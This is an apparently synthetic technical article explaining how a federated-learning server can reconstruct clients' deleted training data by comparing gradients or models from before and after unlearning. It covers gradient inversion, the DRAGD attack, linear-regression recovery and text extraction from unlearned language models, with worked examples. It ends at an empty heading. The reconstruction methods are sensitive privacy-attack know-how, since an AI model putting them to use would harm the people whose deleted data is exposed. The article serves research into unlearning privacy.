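# Reconstructing deleted training data from gradient differences in federated unlearning

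## Federated learning, deletion requests and what the server sees

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client computes an update to the model from its own data and sends only this update to a central server, which merges the updates into the next version of the model. In federated unlearning, a client asks for some of its data to be removed, and the participants change the model so that it behaves as if that data had never contributed. A server that keeps the updates from before and after such a request can compare them. Since 2025, several research groups have shown that this comparison can be enough to rebuild the deleted data, sometimes as a recognisable picture.

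### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and designed the method for data on phones, such as photos and typed messages. In both of the protocols they described, FedSGD and FedAvg, the server starts each round by sending the current parameters wₜ to a random set of clients. These parameters are a list of numbers, 1,663,370 of them in a small network that the team used to recognize handwritten digits.

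In FedSGD, client k runs its nₖ examples through the model and measures the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. It then computes the gradient gₖ, a vector with one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the average loss changes as that parameter changes. The client sends gₖ to the server. The server averages the gradients, weighting each client by its share of the n examples in the round, and moves the parameters a small step against the average. The learning rate η sets the size of the step:

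wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

Photos and messages stay on the phone. Each client sends the server only an exact gradient, computed at parameters the server knows, and the number of examples used to compute it.

FedAvg saves communication by having the client do more work between messages. The client splits its data into batches of size B, goes through all of them E times, and takes a gradient step after every batch. That makes E·nₖ/B steps; with 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes, it makes 240. The client then sends its new parameters vₖ, and the server averages these:

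wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) vₖ

The server still has wₜ, so it can compute the difference wₜ − vₖ, which equals η times the sum of all the gradients the client computed during local training. Only the first gradient was computed at wₜ. The rest were computed at intermediate models that never left the client, so an attacker can only approximate a gradient from a FedAvg update. If the client treats its whole dataset as one batch and passes over it once, the sum has a single term and FedAvg is equivalent to FedSGD. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning*, point out that most unlearning methods use FedAvg while most attacks on federated learning assume FedSGD, so results from the easier FedSGD setting do not automatically carry over to FedAvg.

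McMahan and colleagues wrote that updates "can (and should) be ephemeral", since the server has no reason to store them after applying them. They noted that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. But they also pointed out that if the model takes word counts as its input, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. They thought a dense image network would be harder to attack, though attacks would still be possible.

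### Requests for deletion

Most of the literature starts from the right to have personal data erased, which people have under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act. Erasing a file does not erase what a model has already learned from it, and federated training makes this problem worse. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains that every client trains on the merged model in the following round, so one client's data soon affects the updates of all the others. *Verifiably Forgotten?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a less personal reason for unlearning, describing banks that jointly train an anti-fraud model and must later make it forget outdated transactions. The server may also start unlearning itself, for example after it has caught a client sending malicious updates.

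Requests come in three kinds, which Zhang and colleagues define by splitting each affected client's dataset into a deleted part and a retained part.

- **Sample unlearning:** the client deletes some of its examples and keeps the rest.
- **Client unlearning:** the client deletes everything, so its retained part is empty.
- **Class unlearning:** each affected client deletes every example with a given label, such as all images of the digit 7. The model then loses its ability to recognise that class, as Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, note.

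What an attacker wants to learn depends on the kind of deletion request. Zhou and Zhu try to recover images after sample and client unlearning, but only the label of the deleted class after class unlearning.

Exact unlearning means retraining from scratch on the retained data. This removes the deleted data's influence, but the participants must repeat the whole training run, and many of the original clients may no longer be available. Approximate unlearning starts from the existing model and tries to get close to the retrained one with less work. A common method is gradient ascent, in which the client moves the parameters to raise the loss on the deleted data, the reverse of ordinary training. In the version that Zhang and colleagues implement, the parameters may move at most a fixed distance from the original model, since unlimited ascent would ruin it, and some further training on the retained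 data repairs the damage.

Both definitions concern the new model, not the messages that clients have already sent. Even perfect retraining leaves the server's old records unchanged. One of the goals Liu and colleagues list for federated unlearning is that the process should leak as little as possible beyond what training has already leaked. A method can meet the definition of exact unlearning and still miss this goal.

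Some methods require the server to keep records. FedEraser, an early and influential one, has the server store the clients' updates at regular intervals during training. When a client leaves, the server drops that client's updates and replays the remaining ones from the initial model. At each stored round, the remaining clients compute new update directions on the corrected model, and the server uses them to recalibrate the old updates before applying them. Ng and colleagues report that this runs up to four times faster than retraining. However, it requires the server to keep the very updates that McMahan and colleagues wanted it to throw away. Zhou and Zhu cite such methods to justify assuming that the server stores updates, and the assumption seems fair. Even when the unlearning method needs no archive, a client cannot check whether the server keeps one.

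### The honest-but-curious server

Most of the attacks assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but records and analyses everything it receives. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) allows this server to store each user's updates and process them separately, but not to redesign the model to make an attack easier or send out parameters that differ from the ones training produced. The server cannot process updates separately if a cryptographic protocol reveals only their sum.

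These limits make the assumption weak, so an attack that succeeds within them is more significant. A server that broke them could recover data much more easily. Geiping and colleagues describe how it could place a certain type of layer at the front of the network and then read the input almost directly from the gradient. A careful client might notice such a layer, but it would not notice if the server kept a copy of what it received.

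### Gradient inversion

A fully connected layer gives the simplest demonstration that a gradient can reveal the data it was computed from. The layer maps an input x to outputs y = Ax + b, where the matrix A and the vector b are parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L with respect to row i of A is (∂L/∂yᵢ)·x, and the gradient with respect to bᵢ is ∂L/∂yᵢ. The client sends both gradients, and dividing the first by the second gives x exactly, provided that ∂L/∂yᵢ is not zero. Geiping and colleagues prove that this works for a single input to any network that has a fully connected layer with such a vector b, as long as all the layers before it are also fully connected.

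Image networks rarely start that way, so attackers search for the input instead. This is gradient inversion, and its modern form goes back to Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The attacker begins with a dummy image x′ and a dummy label y′, both random noise, and feeds them through the model to obtain a dummy gradient. The attacker then adjusts the dummy image and label, leaving the model alone, until the dummy gradient matches the observed gradient g:

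minimise over x′ and y′:  ‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖²

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Zhu and colleagues recovered digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces almost perfectly, and sentences nearly word for word. But the conditions were favorable. The networks had random weights, as they would at the start of training, and the team had replaced the usual activation function with a smoother one because the search needs second derivatives.

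Geiping and colleagues made the attack work on trained, realistic networks by changing the distance. The length of a gradient, they argue, mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction carries the information about the image. They therefore compare directions only, using cosine similarity, and add a penalty for rough images. They also take the label y as known, since for classification tasks an attacker can usually compute it from the gradient of the last layer:

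minimise over x′:  1 − ⟨∇L(x′, y), g⟩ / (‖∇L(x′, y)‖ ‖g‖) + α·TV(x′)

TV stands for total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is large for noise and small for most natural pictures, and α sets its weight. Zhou and Zhu, among others, later adopted this general pattern of distance plus penalty for unlearning. In this experiment, the choice of distance mattered more than the penalty. On a trained network, the full method scored 20.1 decibels (higher means closer to the original). Going back to the squared distance lowered the score by 5 decibels, while dropping the smoothness penalty lowered it by less than 0.2.

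The same group extended the attack to FedAvg. The attacker simulates the client's local steps on the dummy image and matches the total change in parameters instead of one gradient. With a single image, the reconstruction still worked after 100 local steps. Batches were harder to reconstruct because their gradient is an average over many images. Most images from a batch of 100 were unrecognisable, but a few were clear enough to identify at a glance, and a client cannot know in advance which ones those will be.

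### Four scores for a reconstructed image

Researchers commonly use four scores to compare reconstructions with the originals. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses MSE on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals −10·log₁₀(MSE), so an MSE of 0.01 corresponds to 20 decibels, and each additional 10 decibels means an MSE ten times smaller. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between their internal features, so a low value means that the images look alike, despite the name.

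For a sense of scale on MSE, Zhu and colleagues reported errors below 0.03 for their own attack and above 0.2 for an earlier method that mostly failed. For the other three scores, *DRAUN* (Lamri, Alam and colleagues, 2025) compares two attacks against the same unlearning method, with results averaged over ten images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. The paper's own attack produced recognisable pictures, while an older attack designed for models trained in one place produced nothing meaningful.

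| Score | Better when | Failed reconstruction | Recognisable reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE (pixels from 0 to 1) | lower | above 0.2 | below 0.03 |
| PSNR | higher | 5.5 dB | 21.1 dB |
| SSIM | higher | 0.004 | 0.64 |
| LPIPS | lower | 0.94 | 0.32 |

These figures are reference points, not thresholds. MSE in particular depends on pixel scaling. *DRAGD* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports MSEs as high as 2.35, which is impossible for pixel values between 0 and 1, so its MSE figures are not comparable with those above. The scores also don't always match how good an image looks. Geiping and colleagues found that their reconstructions from a trained network looked better than those from an untrained one, although the PSNR was lower.

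### The attacks of 2025

Attacks on unlearning began outside federated learning. Quan and Montana (2026), in *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning*, trace them to work by Gao and colleagues in 2022 and by Hu, Bertran and their respective colleagues in 2024, all of whom compared models before and after a deletion. Four federated attacks followed between February and July 2025, and each was presented as a first. In February Zhou and Zhu introduced FUIA as the "first systematic study" of the privacy weaknesses inherent in federated unlearning. In May Zhang and colleagues presented IGF, in which the attacker is an outside auditor who receives gradient differences as proof of deletion, and called these differences a novel attack surface. In June Lamri and colleagues described DRAUN as the first framework for reconstructing deleted data in federated systems, and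 in July Ju and colleagues wrote that DRAGD exploits the gap between gradients before and after unlearning "for the first time". Read broadly, these claims cannot all be true, and FUIA has the earliest date. The later three are better understood as new variants: IGF changes who attacks, DRAUN drops the assumption that the attacker knows how the client unlearned, and DRAGD reconstructs the retained data first and uses it to recover the deleted data. In August *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning* (2025) described an attack in which the server tries to infer only the labels of the deleted data, and in September 2026 Quan and Montana made the attacker a malicious client instead of the server.

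## Why the difference between two gradients contains the deleted data

The gradient that a client sends in FedSGD is the average of the gradients of its individual examples. When the client deletes an example, that example's gradient drops out of the average and the others stay. A server that kept the old average can subtract the new one from it to get the gradient of the deleted data. The subtraction is exact only if the client computed both averages at the same model parameters. In real attacks it usually did not, which causes much of the difficulty.

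### The subtraction

Suppose a client holds n examples and deletes m of them. Write ∇ℓⱼ(w) for the gradient of the loss on example j at parameters w. Before the deletion the client sends ḡ(w), the mean gradient over all n examples. Afterwards it sends ḡ′(w), the mean over the n − m retained ones. Multiplying each mean by its number of examples turns it back into a sum. The retained examples appear in both sums and cancel:

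n·ḡ(w) − (n − m)·ḡ′(w) = Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(w), with j running over the m deleted examples

The server has everything on the left-hand side. It even knows n and n − m, because clients report how many examples they used. Nothing here depends on the type of model, as long as the total loss is a sum of one term per example. (Networks with batch normalisation are an exception, because during training their output for one image depends on the other images in the batch.)

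Subtracting one gradient from the other makes inversion much easier for the attacker. Geiping and colleagues found that ordinary gradient inversion mostly fails on a batch of 100 images. But if the client deletes one of the 100 at someone's request and sends a new gradient at the same parameters, the subtraction leaves the server with the gradient of the deleted image alone, and a single image is the easiest case for inversion.

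### An example with three data points

A linear regression model with two inputs predicts ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and its loss on one example is half the squared error, ½(ŷ − y)². The gradient of this loss is (ŷ − y)·x with respect to the weights and ŷ − y with respect to the bias b. If all three parameters are zero, every prediction is zero, so an example contributes −y·x to the weight gradient and −y to the bias gradient.

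| Example | Input x | Target y | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | (−1, −2) | −1 |
| 2 | (3, 0) | 2 | (−6, 0) | −2 |
| 3, later deleted | (2, 5) | 3 | (−6, −15) | −3 |
| Sum before deletion | | | (−13, −17) | −6 |
| Sum after deletion | | | (−7, −2) | −3 |

Subtracting the last row from the one above it gives (−6, −15; −3), where the number after the semicolon is the bias entry. Dividing the weight entries by the bias entry gives the deleted input, (2, 5). The server can also recover the target, which is the only other part of the record. The bias entry equals the prediction minus the target, and the prediction was zero, so the target was 3.

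The multiplication by n and n − m is necessary. If the server subtracted the two means directly, the same division would give (1.67, 9.33), which is not close to anything in the dataset.

Deleting several examples at once also prevents the division from recovering a single input. If the client deletes examples 2 and 3 together, the difference is (−12, −15; −5), and the division gives (2.4, 3), an average of the two deleted inputs weighted by their errors. Neural networks give the attacker more chances, because each neuron in a fully connected layer has its own weights and bias, and with common activation functions a neuron responds to only some inputs. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *ARES* that the division for a neuron recovers an input exactly if it is the only one in the batch that activates that neuron. In their attack, a malicious server sets the biases so that different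 inputs activate different neurons. An honest-but-curious server has to use the weights and biases that training produced.

In a deep network, the division returns the input to the layer it is applied to. Geiping and colleagues show that it works for a fully connected layer at any depth, but near the end of an image classifier that input is a list of features, not a picture. To recover the picture, the attacker uses gradient inversion, searching for m dummy images whose summed gradient matches the difference.

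### What happens when the parameters have moved

The server has usually updated the model between the two gradients. Suppose that in the example above the weights are (0.5, 0) and the bias is still 0 when the client computes its second gradient. The model now predicts 0.5 for the first example and 1.5 for the second, so both errors are −0.5 and the retained gradients sum to (−2, −1; −1). The server subtracts this from the old sum and gets (−11, −16; −5). Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives (2.2, 3.2), which is wrong, and the server could not tell this from the numbers.

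The error has a general form. Let w be the old parameters and w′ the new ones:

n·ḡ(w) − (n − m)·ḡ′(w′) = Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(w) − H̄·(w′ − w)

H̄ is the Hessian of the summed loss over the retained examples, averaged along the straight line from w to w′. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each entry of the gradient changes when each parameter changes. In linear regression the Hessian doesn't depend on the parameters, so the formula is easy to check. Here H̄·(w′ − w) is (5, 1; 2), and subtracting it from the true gradient (−6, −15; −3) gives the (−11, −16; −5) that the server saw.

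The error term is a sum over the retained data, so it grows with the number of retained examples, while the gradient of one deleted example stays the same size. If the client holds 100 copies of each of the two retained points, the same shift in the weights produces an error of (500, 100; 200), and the server's division returns about (2.49, 0.57). This is almost exactly a weighted average of the two retained inputs, and the deleted input contributes almost nothing. Someone who deletes one photo out of thousands therefore has some accidental protection, provided that the weights have shifted.

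The model does not always change between the two gradients. If the participants unlearn exactly, by retraining from the same initial model, a client that takes part in the first round of both runs computes its first gradient at identical parameters each time. Under FedSGD, the drift term is then zero and the subtraction is exact. In this case, the strictest way to remove the data from the model also gives the server the cleanest possible pair of gradients.

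A server can also remove the drift if it knows the retained examples. In the three-point case, it computes their gradient at the old parameters, (−7, −2; −3), subtracts this from the old sum, (−13, −17; −6), and recovers (2, 5) exactly. It does not need the second gradient, and it learns from the deletion request only that there is something to look for.

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied an attacker who knows every training example except one but sees only the final model. At the parameters that minimise the total loss, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so the missing example's gradient is minus the sum of the others. For linear and logistic regression with a bias term, dividing that example's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the example exactly, whether or not the model has overfitted. For neural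 networks, they trained a second network to turn a model's parameters into the missing image. This worked on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but failed when the attacker did not know the random initial parameters. A federated server has these parameters because it sends them out to clients.

Balle and colleagues call their attacker "powerful, albeit unrealistic", and use it mainly because a defence that stops it will stop weaker attackers too. Few servers will know all of a client's retained data, but a server can try to approximate it. The DRAGD attack of Ju and colleagues does this by reconstructing the retained data before the deleted data.

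A curious server could also try to estimate the drift term directly. In *FedRecover* (2022), a method for repairing a model that malicious clients have poisoned, the server makes a similar estimate. It stores past changes in the model and the matching changes in each client's updates, then uses them to approximate the product of the averaged Hessian and a parameter change. To do the same after a deletion, the curious server would need several of a client's updates, computed on the retained data at different parameters.

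### Attacks on two versions of a model

Before the attacks on federated unlearning, attackers worked from two versions of a trained model, without gradients to subtract. The earliest attackers could see only the models' outputs.

In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) studied the opposite of deletion, where a model's owner updates it with new data. Their attacker queries the model before and after the update with the same 100 inputs and records how the predicted probabilities change. The attacker also trains a similar model, simulates 10,000 updates to it, and fits a neural network that maps each resulting change in predictions to the data that caused it. When the update was a single CIFAR-10 image, the attack identified its class correctly 96% of the time. It could also generate an image closer to the true one, by mean squared error, than a random picture of the same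 class.

In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020), Chen, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that these images did not look much like the originals. They studied an easier problem, which was whether an attacker can tell that a model's owner trained on a given example and later removed it. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a deleted example above one that was never in the training set, so guessing scores 0.5. On a decision tree that generalised well, the usual attack on the original model alone scored about 0.5, while their attack, which also used the unlearned model, scored 0.89. Asking for deletion had therefore created a privacy leak that barely existed before. In *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022), Gao and colleagues went beyond detecting deletions and reconstructed deleted images from nearest-neighbour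 classifiers, which keep their training examples and compare new inputs with them.

#### Exact recovery from linear regression

*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest result. The attacker has the parameters β⁺ of a regression model trained on all the data, and the parameters β⁻ of a second model retrained from scratch without one example (x, y). Each model is at the minimum of its own loss, where its gradient is zero, so subtracting the gradients reveals nothing about the example. The information is in the difference between β⁺ and β⁻.

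Let X be the matrix with one training input per row, including a constant 1 for the bias, and let t be the list of targets. Let C = XᵀX + λI, where λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters. The best-fitting parameters before and after the deletion satisfy

Cβ⁺ = Xᵀt  and  (C − xxᵀ)β⁻ = Xᵀt − y·x

and subtracting one equation from the other leaves

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = α·x, where α = y − xᵀβ⁻

The number α is the error that the retrained model makes on the deleted example. The attacker does not know α but can remove it by dividing the whole vector by its last entry, because the last entry of x is the constant 1.

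The three data points from before illustrate this with λ = 0. The parameters (0.875, 0.375; −0.625) fit all three examples perfectly. After the deletion, (0.5, 0; 0.5) is one of many perfect fits to the remaining two. Subtracting the new parameters from the old gives (0.375, 0.375; −1.125). The matrix C has rows (14, 12, 6), (12, 29, 7) and (6, 7, 3), and multiplying it by this difference gives (3, 7.5; 1.5). Dividing by 1.5 gives (2, 5) again. The method fails without C, because dividing the raw difference by its own bias entry gives (−0.33, −0.33).

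C depends on private data, so the attacker estimates it from public examples drawn from the same population. The estimate can be off by a constant factor, since the division removes that too. On US census data, with income as the target, Bertran and colleagues recovered deleted records almost perfectly. An attack that only tried to tell who was in the training data did little better than guessing on such models, so people had thought they were safe. The owner had fully retrained the second model in every case, so imperfect unlearning cannot explain the leak.

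For other kinds of model, C gives way to the Hessian H of the average loss:

nH(β⁺ − β⁻) ≈ −∇ℓ(β⁺; x, y)

This is the drift term that corrupted the deleted gradient in the previous section. When both models are fully trained, it equals that gradient, up to sign and approximation error. Bertran and colleagues tested the formula on simple image classifiers, including some that apply a fixed random transformation to the pixels and train only a final layer on the result. On digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, their reconstructions were closer to the deleted images than either of two baselines: the average public image and the public image whose prediction had changed most. But on census data, the attack only matched the second baseline against one type of classifier (a support vector machine with random features).

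None of this scales easily to deep networks. The small digit recogniser of McMahan and colleagues has 1.66 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 2.8 trillion entries. Bertran and colleagues suggest computing products with the Hessian without forming the full matrix, but their experiments use only simple models.

#### Treating the parameter change as a gradient

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, attack deep networks without using the Hessian. In their scenario, a developer uploads a trained model to a hosting company, then uploads a new version after a deletion. The host is honest but curious, has both sets of parameters, and does not know which unlearning method the developer used. It treats the difference between the two sets as an estimate of the deleted image's gradient and runs the inversion method of Geiping and colleagues on it. That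 method compares only the directions of gradients, which suits this setting because the host cannot know the scale of the change.

The quality of the estimate depends on how the developer unlearned. Hu and colleagues pre-trained each network on 80% of the training images, which stood for public data, and fine-tuned it on the other 20% as private data. Their approximate method computes the gradient of the deleted image at the pre-trained model, scales it, and adds it back to the fine-tuned parameters to undo the training step. The change in parameters is therefore a multiple of the deleted gradient. (Hu and colleagues write the difference as old minus new, but because the method adds the gradient, new minus old gives the correct sign.) The attacker computes dummy gradients at the fine-tuned model instead of the pre-trained one, which leaves a mismatch. After a single pass of fine-tuning, the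 two models are still close, and the attack recovered recognisable objects from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the larger photographs of STL-10. More passes made the reconstructions worse.

The attack did not produce clear pictures against exact unlearning, in which the developer repeated the fine-tuning without the deleted image. Hu and colleagues attribute this to randomness in retraining. The regression example suggests a further reason, because its raw parameter change pointed in a very different direction from the deleted input even without randomness.

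The gap narrowed when the private dataset had only eight images, one of them deleted. Reconstructions averaged 13.2 decibels PSNR and 0.34 LPIPS after exact unlearning, against 12.8 decibels and 0.32 after approximate unlearning. These averages fall between a failed and a recognisable reconstruction, but individual results varied widely. The best image after exact unlearning reached 25.2 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.024, which is close to a copy. Hu and colleagues concede that such a small dataset may not be practical, although a single client in federated learning can easily have less data than a company training its own model.

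Deleting many images together made recovery harder. When the developer removed 128 at once, Hu and colleagues still showed five hand-picked, readable reconstructions.

Another attack uses only the model's outputs and identifies only the class of the deleted images. For each class, the attacker builds ten inputs that the original model assigns to that class with near certainty, then finds the class for which the new model's confidence drops most. When the developer deleted half of a class, the attack identified the class in all ten trials after approximate unlearning and in seven of ten after retraining. When the developer deleted a tenth of the class, it succeeded in nine of ten trials after approximate unlearning and in three of ten after retraining.

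#### Deleted text

Language models leak in much the same way. *TRACE* (2026) compares a language model before and after approximate unlearning, looking for the leak of words that McMahan and colleagues had noticed in gradients. The model stores a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the attack picks out the tokens whose vectors changed. It then builds sentences from these tokens, one token at a time, and keeps the sentences that are likely under the original model but much less likely under the unlearned one. In one test, the developer had used gradient ascent to make LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, forget a set of questions and answers. TRACE recovered 95% of the deleted texts in full when there were eight, and 71% when there were 128.

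Exact retraining made the attack much less effective, though the attack still recovered a small fraction of the texts completely. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) had already targeted exact retraining. It treats unlearning as fine-tuning in reverse and uses the difference between the two models' predictions to steer the generated text towards the deleted text. According to *TRACE*, however, this method requires the attacker to already know how the deleted text begins.

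In all these centralised attacks, one developer changes the model, and the deletion accounts for most of the difference between the two versions. In federated unlearning, as Zhou and Zhu point out, the difference between two global models also contains every other client's gradients, so an attacker has to separate the right client's contribution from the rest before inverting it.

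## Recovering the retained data first, then the deleted data

A server that knew the retained examples could remove the error caused by the change in parameters. The DRAGD attack of Ju and colleagues gives the server an approximation of those examples. The server first reconstructs the retained images from the gradient that the client sends after the deletion. It then holds these images fixed and reconstructs the deleted ones from the gradient that the client sent before the deletion. The server receives each client's gradient individually, so it does not have to separate one client's data from another's.

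### The two stages

As before, the client holds n images and deletes m of them. It sends the mean gradient ḡ(w) before the deletion, at parameters w, and the mean gradient ḡ′(w′) afterwards, at parameters w′. In stage one, the server fills a set R with n − m dummy images of random noise and feeds them through the new model. It adjusts them until their mean gradient matches the one it received:

minimise over R:  ‖(1/(n − m)) Σ ∇ℓ(x; w′) − ḡ′(w′)‖², with x running over R

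This is the gradient inversion of Zhu and colleagues, applied to the second gradient alone.

In stage two, the server creates a set F of m new dummy images, adds them to R, and feeds all n images through the old model. It now matches the old gradient and adjusts only the images in F:

minimise over F:  ‖(1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(x; w) − ḡ(w)‖², with x running over F and R together

Despite the attack's name, the server never subtracts one observed gradient from the other. Freezing R does the work of a subtraction. The gradient of R at the old parameters is then a constant, and the stage-two distance can be rearranged as

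(1/n²)·‖Σ_F ∇ℓ(x; w) − [n·ḡ(w) − Σ_R ∇ℓ(x; w)]‖²

The expression in square brackets is the old gradient sum minus the retained images' contribution, both computed at the old parameters. If stage one recovered the retained images exactly, this difference is the exact gradient of the deleted images, however much the model has changed since. Plain subtraction is inexact under batch normalisation, but stage two can in principle reproduce the normalisation's effect by running all n images together in the joint batch.

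In the three-point regression example, stage one could recover the wrong retained data. After the weights moved to (0.5, 0), the gradients of the two retained points summed to (−2, −1; −1). Two copies of an invented point, with input (2, 1) and target 1.5, give the same sum, so stage one could return them instead. At the old parameters, the invented pair gives (−6, −3; −3), while the true pair gives (−7, −2; −3). Subtracting the invented pair's gradient from the old sum, (−13, −17; −6), leaves (−7, −14; −3), and dividing the first two numbers by the third gives an input of (2.33, 4.67). The deleted input was (2, 5), and the uncorrected subtraction gave (2.2, 3.2). The wrong retained data still removed most of the error here, though other matching pairs would do less well. Several pairs can match because the three parameters give only three equations for six unknown numbers. A neural network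 gives far more equations, but each additional retained image adds hundreds or thousands of unknown pixels.

To run the attack, the server needs both versions of the model, both gradients from the same client, and a label for every dummy image. It also needs the numbers n and m, which clients normally report. Ju and colleagues set the number of dummy images equal to the number of deleted ones and do not test what happens if the server has the wrong number. They also do not explain where the labels come from, though the server can often infer them from the last layer's gradient.

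An attacker can also remove the retained images' influence without reconstructing them. *WARP* (2025) describes an attack on approximate unlearning, where the update mixes gradients from retained and deleted data. Inverting this mixed update directly worked poorly, even with the best available inversion methods. The attack worked better when a filter first removed the directions that the retained data's gradients still occupied after unlearning and kept those that were active before it. This supports DRAGD's premise that an attacker should deal with the retained data before looking for the deleted data.

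### Starting from public images

DRAGDP is the same attack, except that in stage two the server starts from public images instead of noise. This should help because all faces have eyes, a nose and a mouth in roughly the same places, so a search that starts from another face has less to reconstruct.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning*, had already studied how much the starting image matters. In their attack, called CPL, starting from a small patch of noise repeated across the image worked better than starting from noise everywhere, and so did starting from a plain dark, light or coloured image. They called an example from the same class as the private image the "theoretical optimal" start. For faces labelled by name, that would mean another photo of the same person. They also derived a bound on the error remaining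 after T steps, proportional to the squared distance between the starting image and the solution, divided by T. The bound assumes a convex problem, with no false minima to get stuck in, which is doubtful for a deep network. But their experiments also showed that the starting image matters. When they started from noise, changing only the random seed led to very different reconstructions, and in some cases the attack recovered the label but not the image.

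*Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) provides more recent support. It trains a generator to produce a rough image directly from a gradient, then uses that image as the starting point for ordinary gradient inversion. On a ResNet, a common type of image network, inversion converged faster and reached a better result than it did without the generated image. It also restored fine detail that the generated image lacked. DRAGDP's starting point is cruder because its public images are unrelated to the observed gradient.

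### The results on digits and faces

Ju and colleagues tested the attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on LFW, about 13,000 face photographs of 5,749 people, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. For both, they used a small network, a version of LeNet with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. In the main MNIST experiment, the client deleted 12 of its 16 images. They used fewer images for the face experiments because they judged that the gradient of such a small network could not carry enough information for more.

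The baseline was DLG, the attack by Zhu and colleagues. The stage-one row below covers the retained images, and the next two rows cover the reconstruction of deleted data.

| Attack | MNIST PSNR | MNIST SSIM | Faces PSNR | Faces SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLG | 7.21 | 0.218 | 5.94 | 0.146 |
| Stage one only | 47.34 | 1.000 | 27.18 | 0.963 |
| DRAGD | 18.32 | 0.488 | 13.12 | 0.448 |
| DRAGDP | 24.86 | 0.849 | 21.40 | 0.879 |

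Stage one recovers the four retained digits almost perfectly. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of unknowns. Four digits of 28 by 28 pixels have 3,136 pixels in total, while 16 have 12,544. Zhu and colleagues had suggested another reason why large batches are hard. The gradient does not depend on the order of the images, so a batch of N images has N! equally good solutions, and the search can be pulled towards several at once. There are 24 such solutions for four images and about 21 trillion for 16.

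DRAGD reconstructed the deleted digits more clearly than DLG did, although it still failed on some. DRAGDP was more consistent. The researchers acknowledge that DRAGD failed to reconstruct the deleted face images. Only DRAGDP produced a useful result on faces.

An SSIM of 0.448 is surprisingly high for a failure. One explanation is that SSIM may not reflect what people can recognise. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) found that PSNR and SSIM correlated only weakly with whether people could recognise images that four attacks had reconstructed from five datasets. Another possibility is that the average includes the frozen images. Ju and colleagues don't state whether the DRAGD scores cover only the deleted images or the whole set. If the MNIST scores cover all 16 digits, including four near-perfect ones, then the 12 deleted digits average only about 8.7 decibels and an SSIM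 of 0.32, which is not much better than DLG. DRAGDP would still do well in that case, with about 17.4 decibels and 0.80. The description of the digits as mostly clear suggests that the scores cover only deleted images, but the result for faces suggests the opposite.

#### How much came from the public images?

DRAGDP poses a further difficulty because its starting image already resembles the answer. *Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tries to define when an output counts as a reconstruction attack. Under its definition, Narcissus resiliency, an attack counts against a system only if the attacker's output matches the actual dataset better than it would match a fresh dataset from the same source. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) illustrates this with a source of images in which every large dataset contains the Mona Lisa. An attacker who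 "reconstructs" the Mona Lisa has learned nothing from the system, because anyone could have guessed it.

Many handwritten sevens look alike, as do many faces at 32 by 32 pixels, so the public images used to start the search may already resemble the deleted ones. Scoring the two sets against each other before the search begins would be a simple control, but Ju and colleagues do not report it. They also do not name the public dataset. If it was LFW, which has more than two photos per person on average, some of the starting images could show the same people as the deleted photos. The gradient probably contributes a good deal, because 21 decibels is a close match for a face, but without the control nobody can tell how much of the 0.879 score was there at the start.

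The researchers compared DRAGDP with one other starting image, the repeated patch of noise from Wei and colleagues. On MNIST, the patch made almost no difference, with an SSIM of 0.628 against 0.631 for plain DRAGD, while public images raised it to 0.899. On faces, the SSIM was 0.521 with the patch, 0.510 with plain DRAGD and 0.867 with public images. So the benefit comes from the content of the public images, not merely from starting with a regular pattern.

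### Photographs and larger networks

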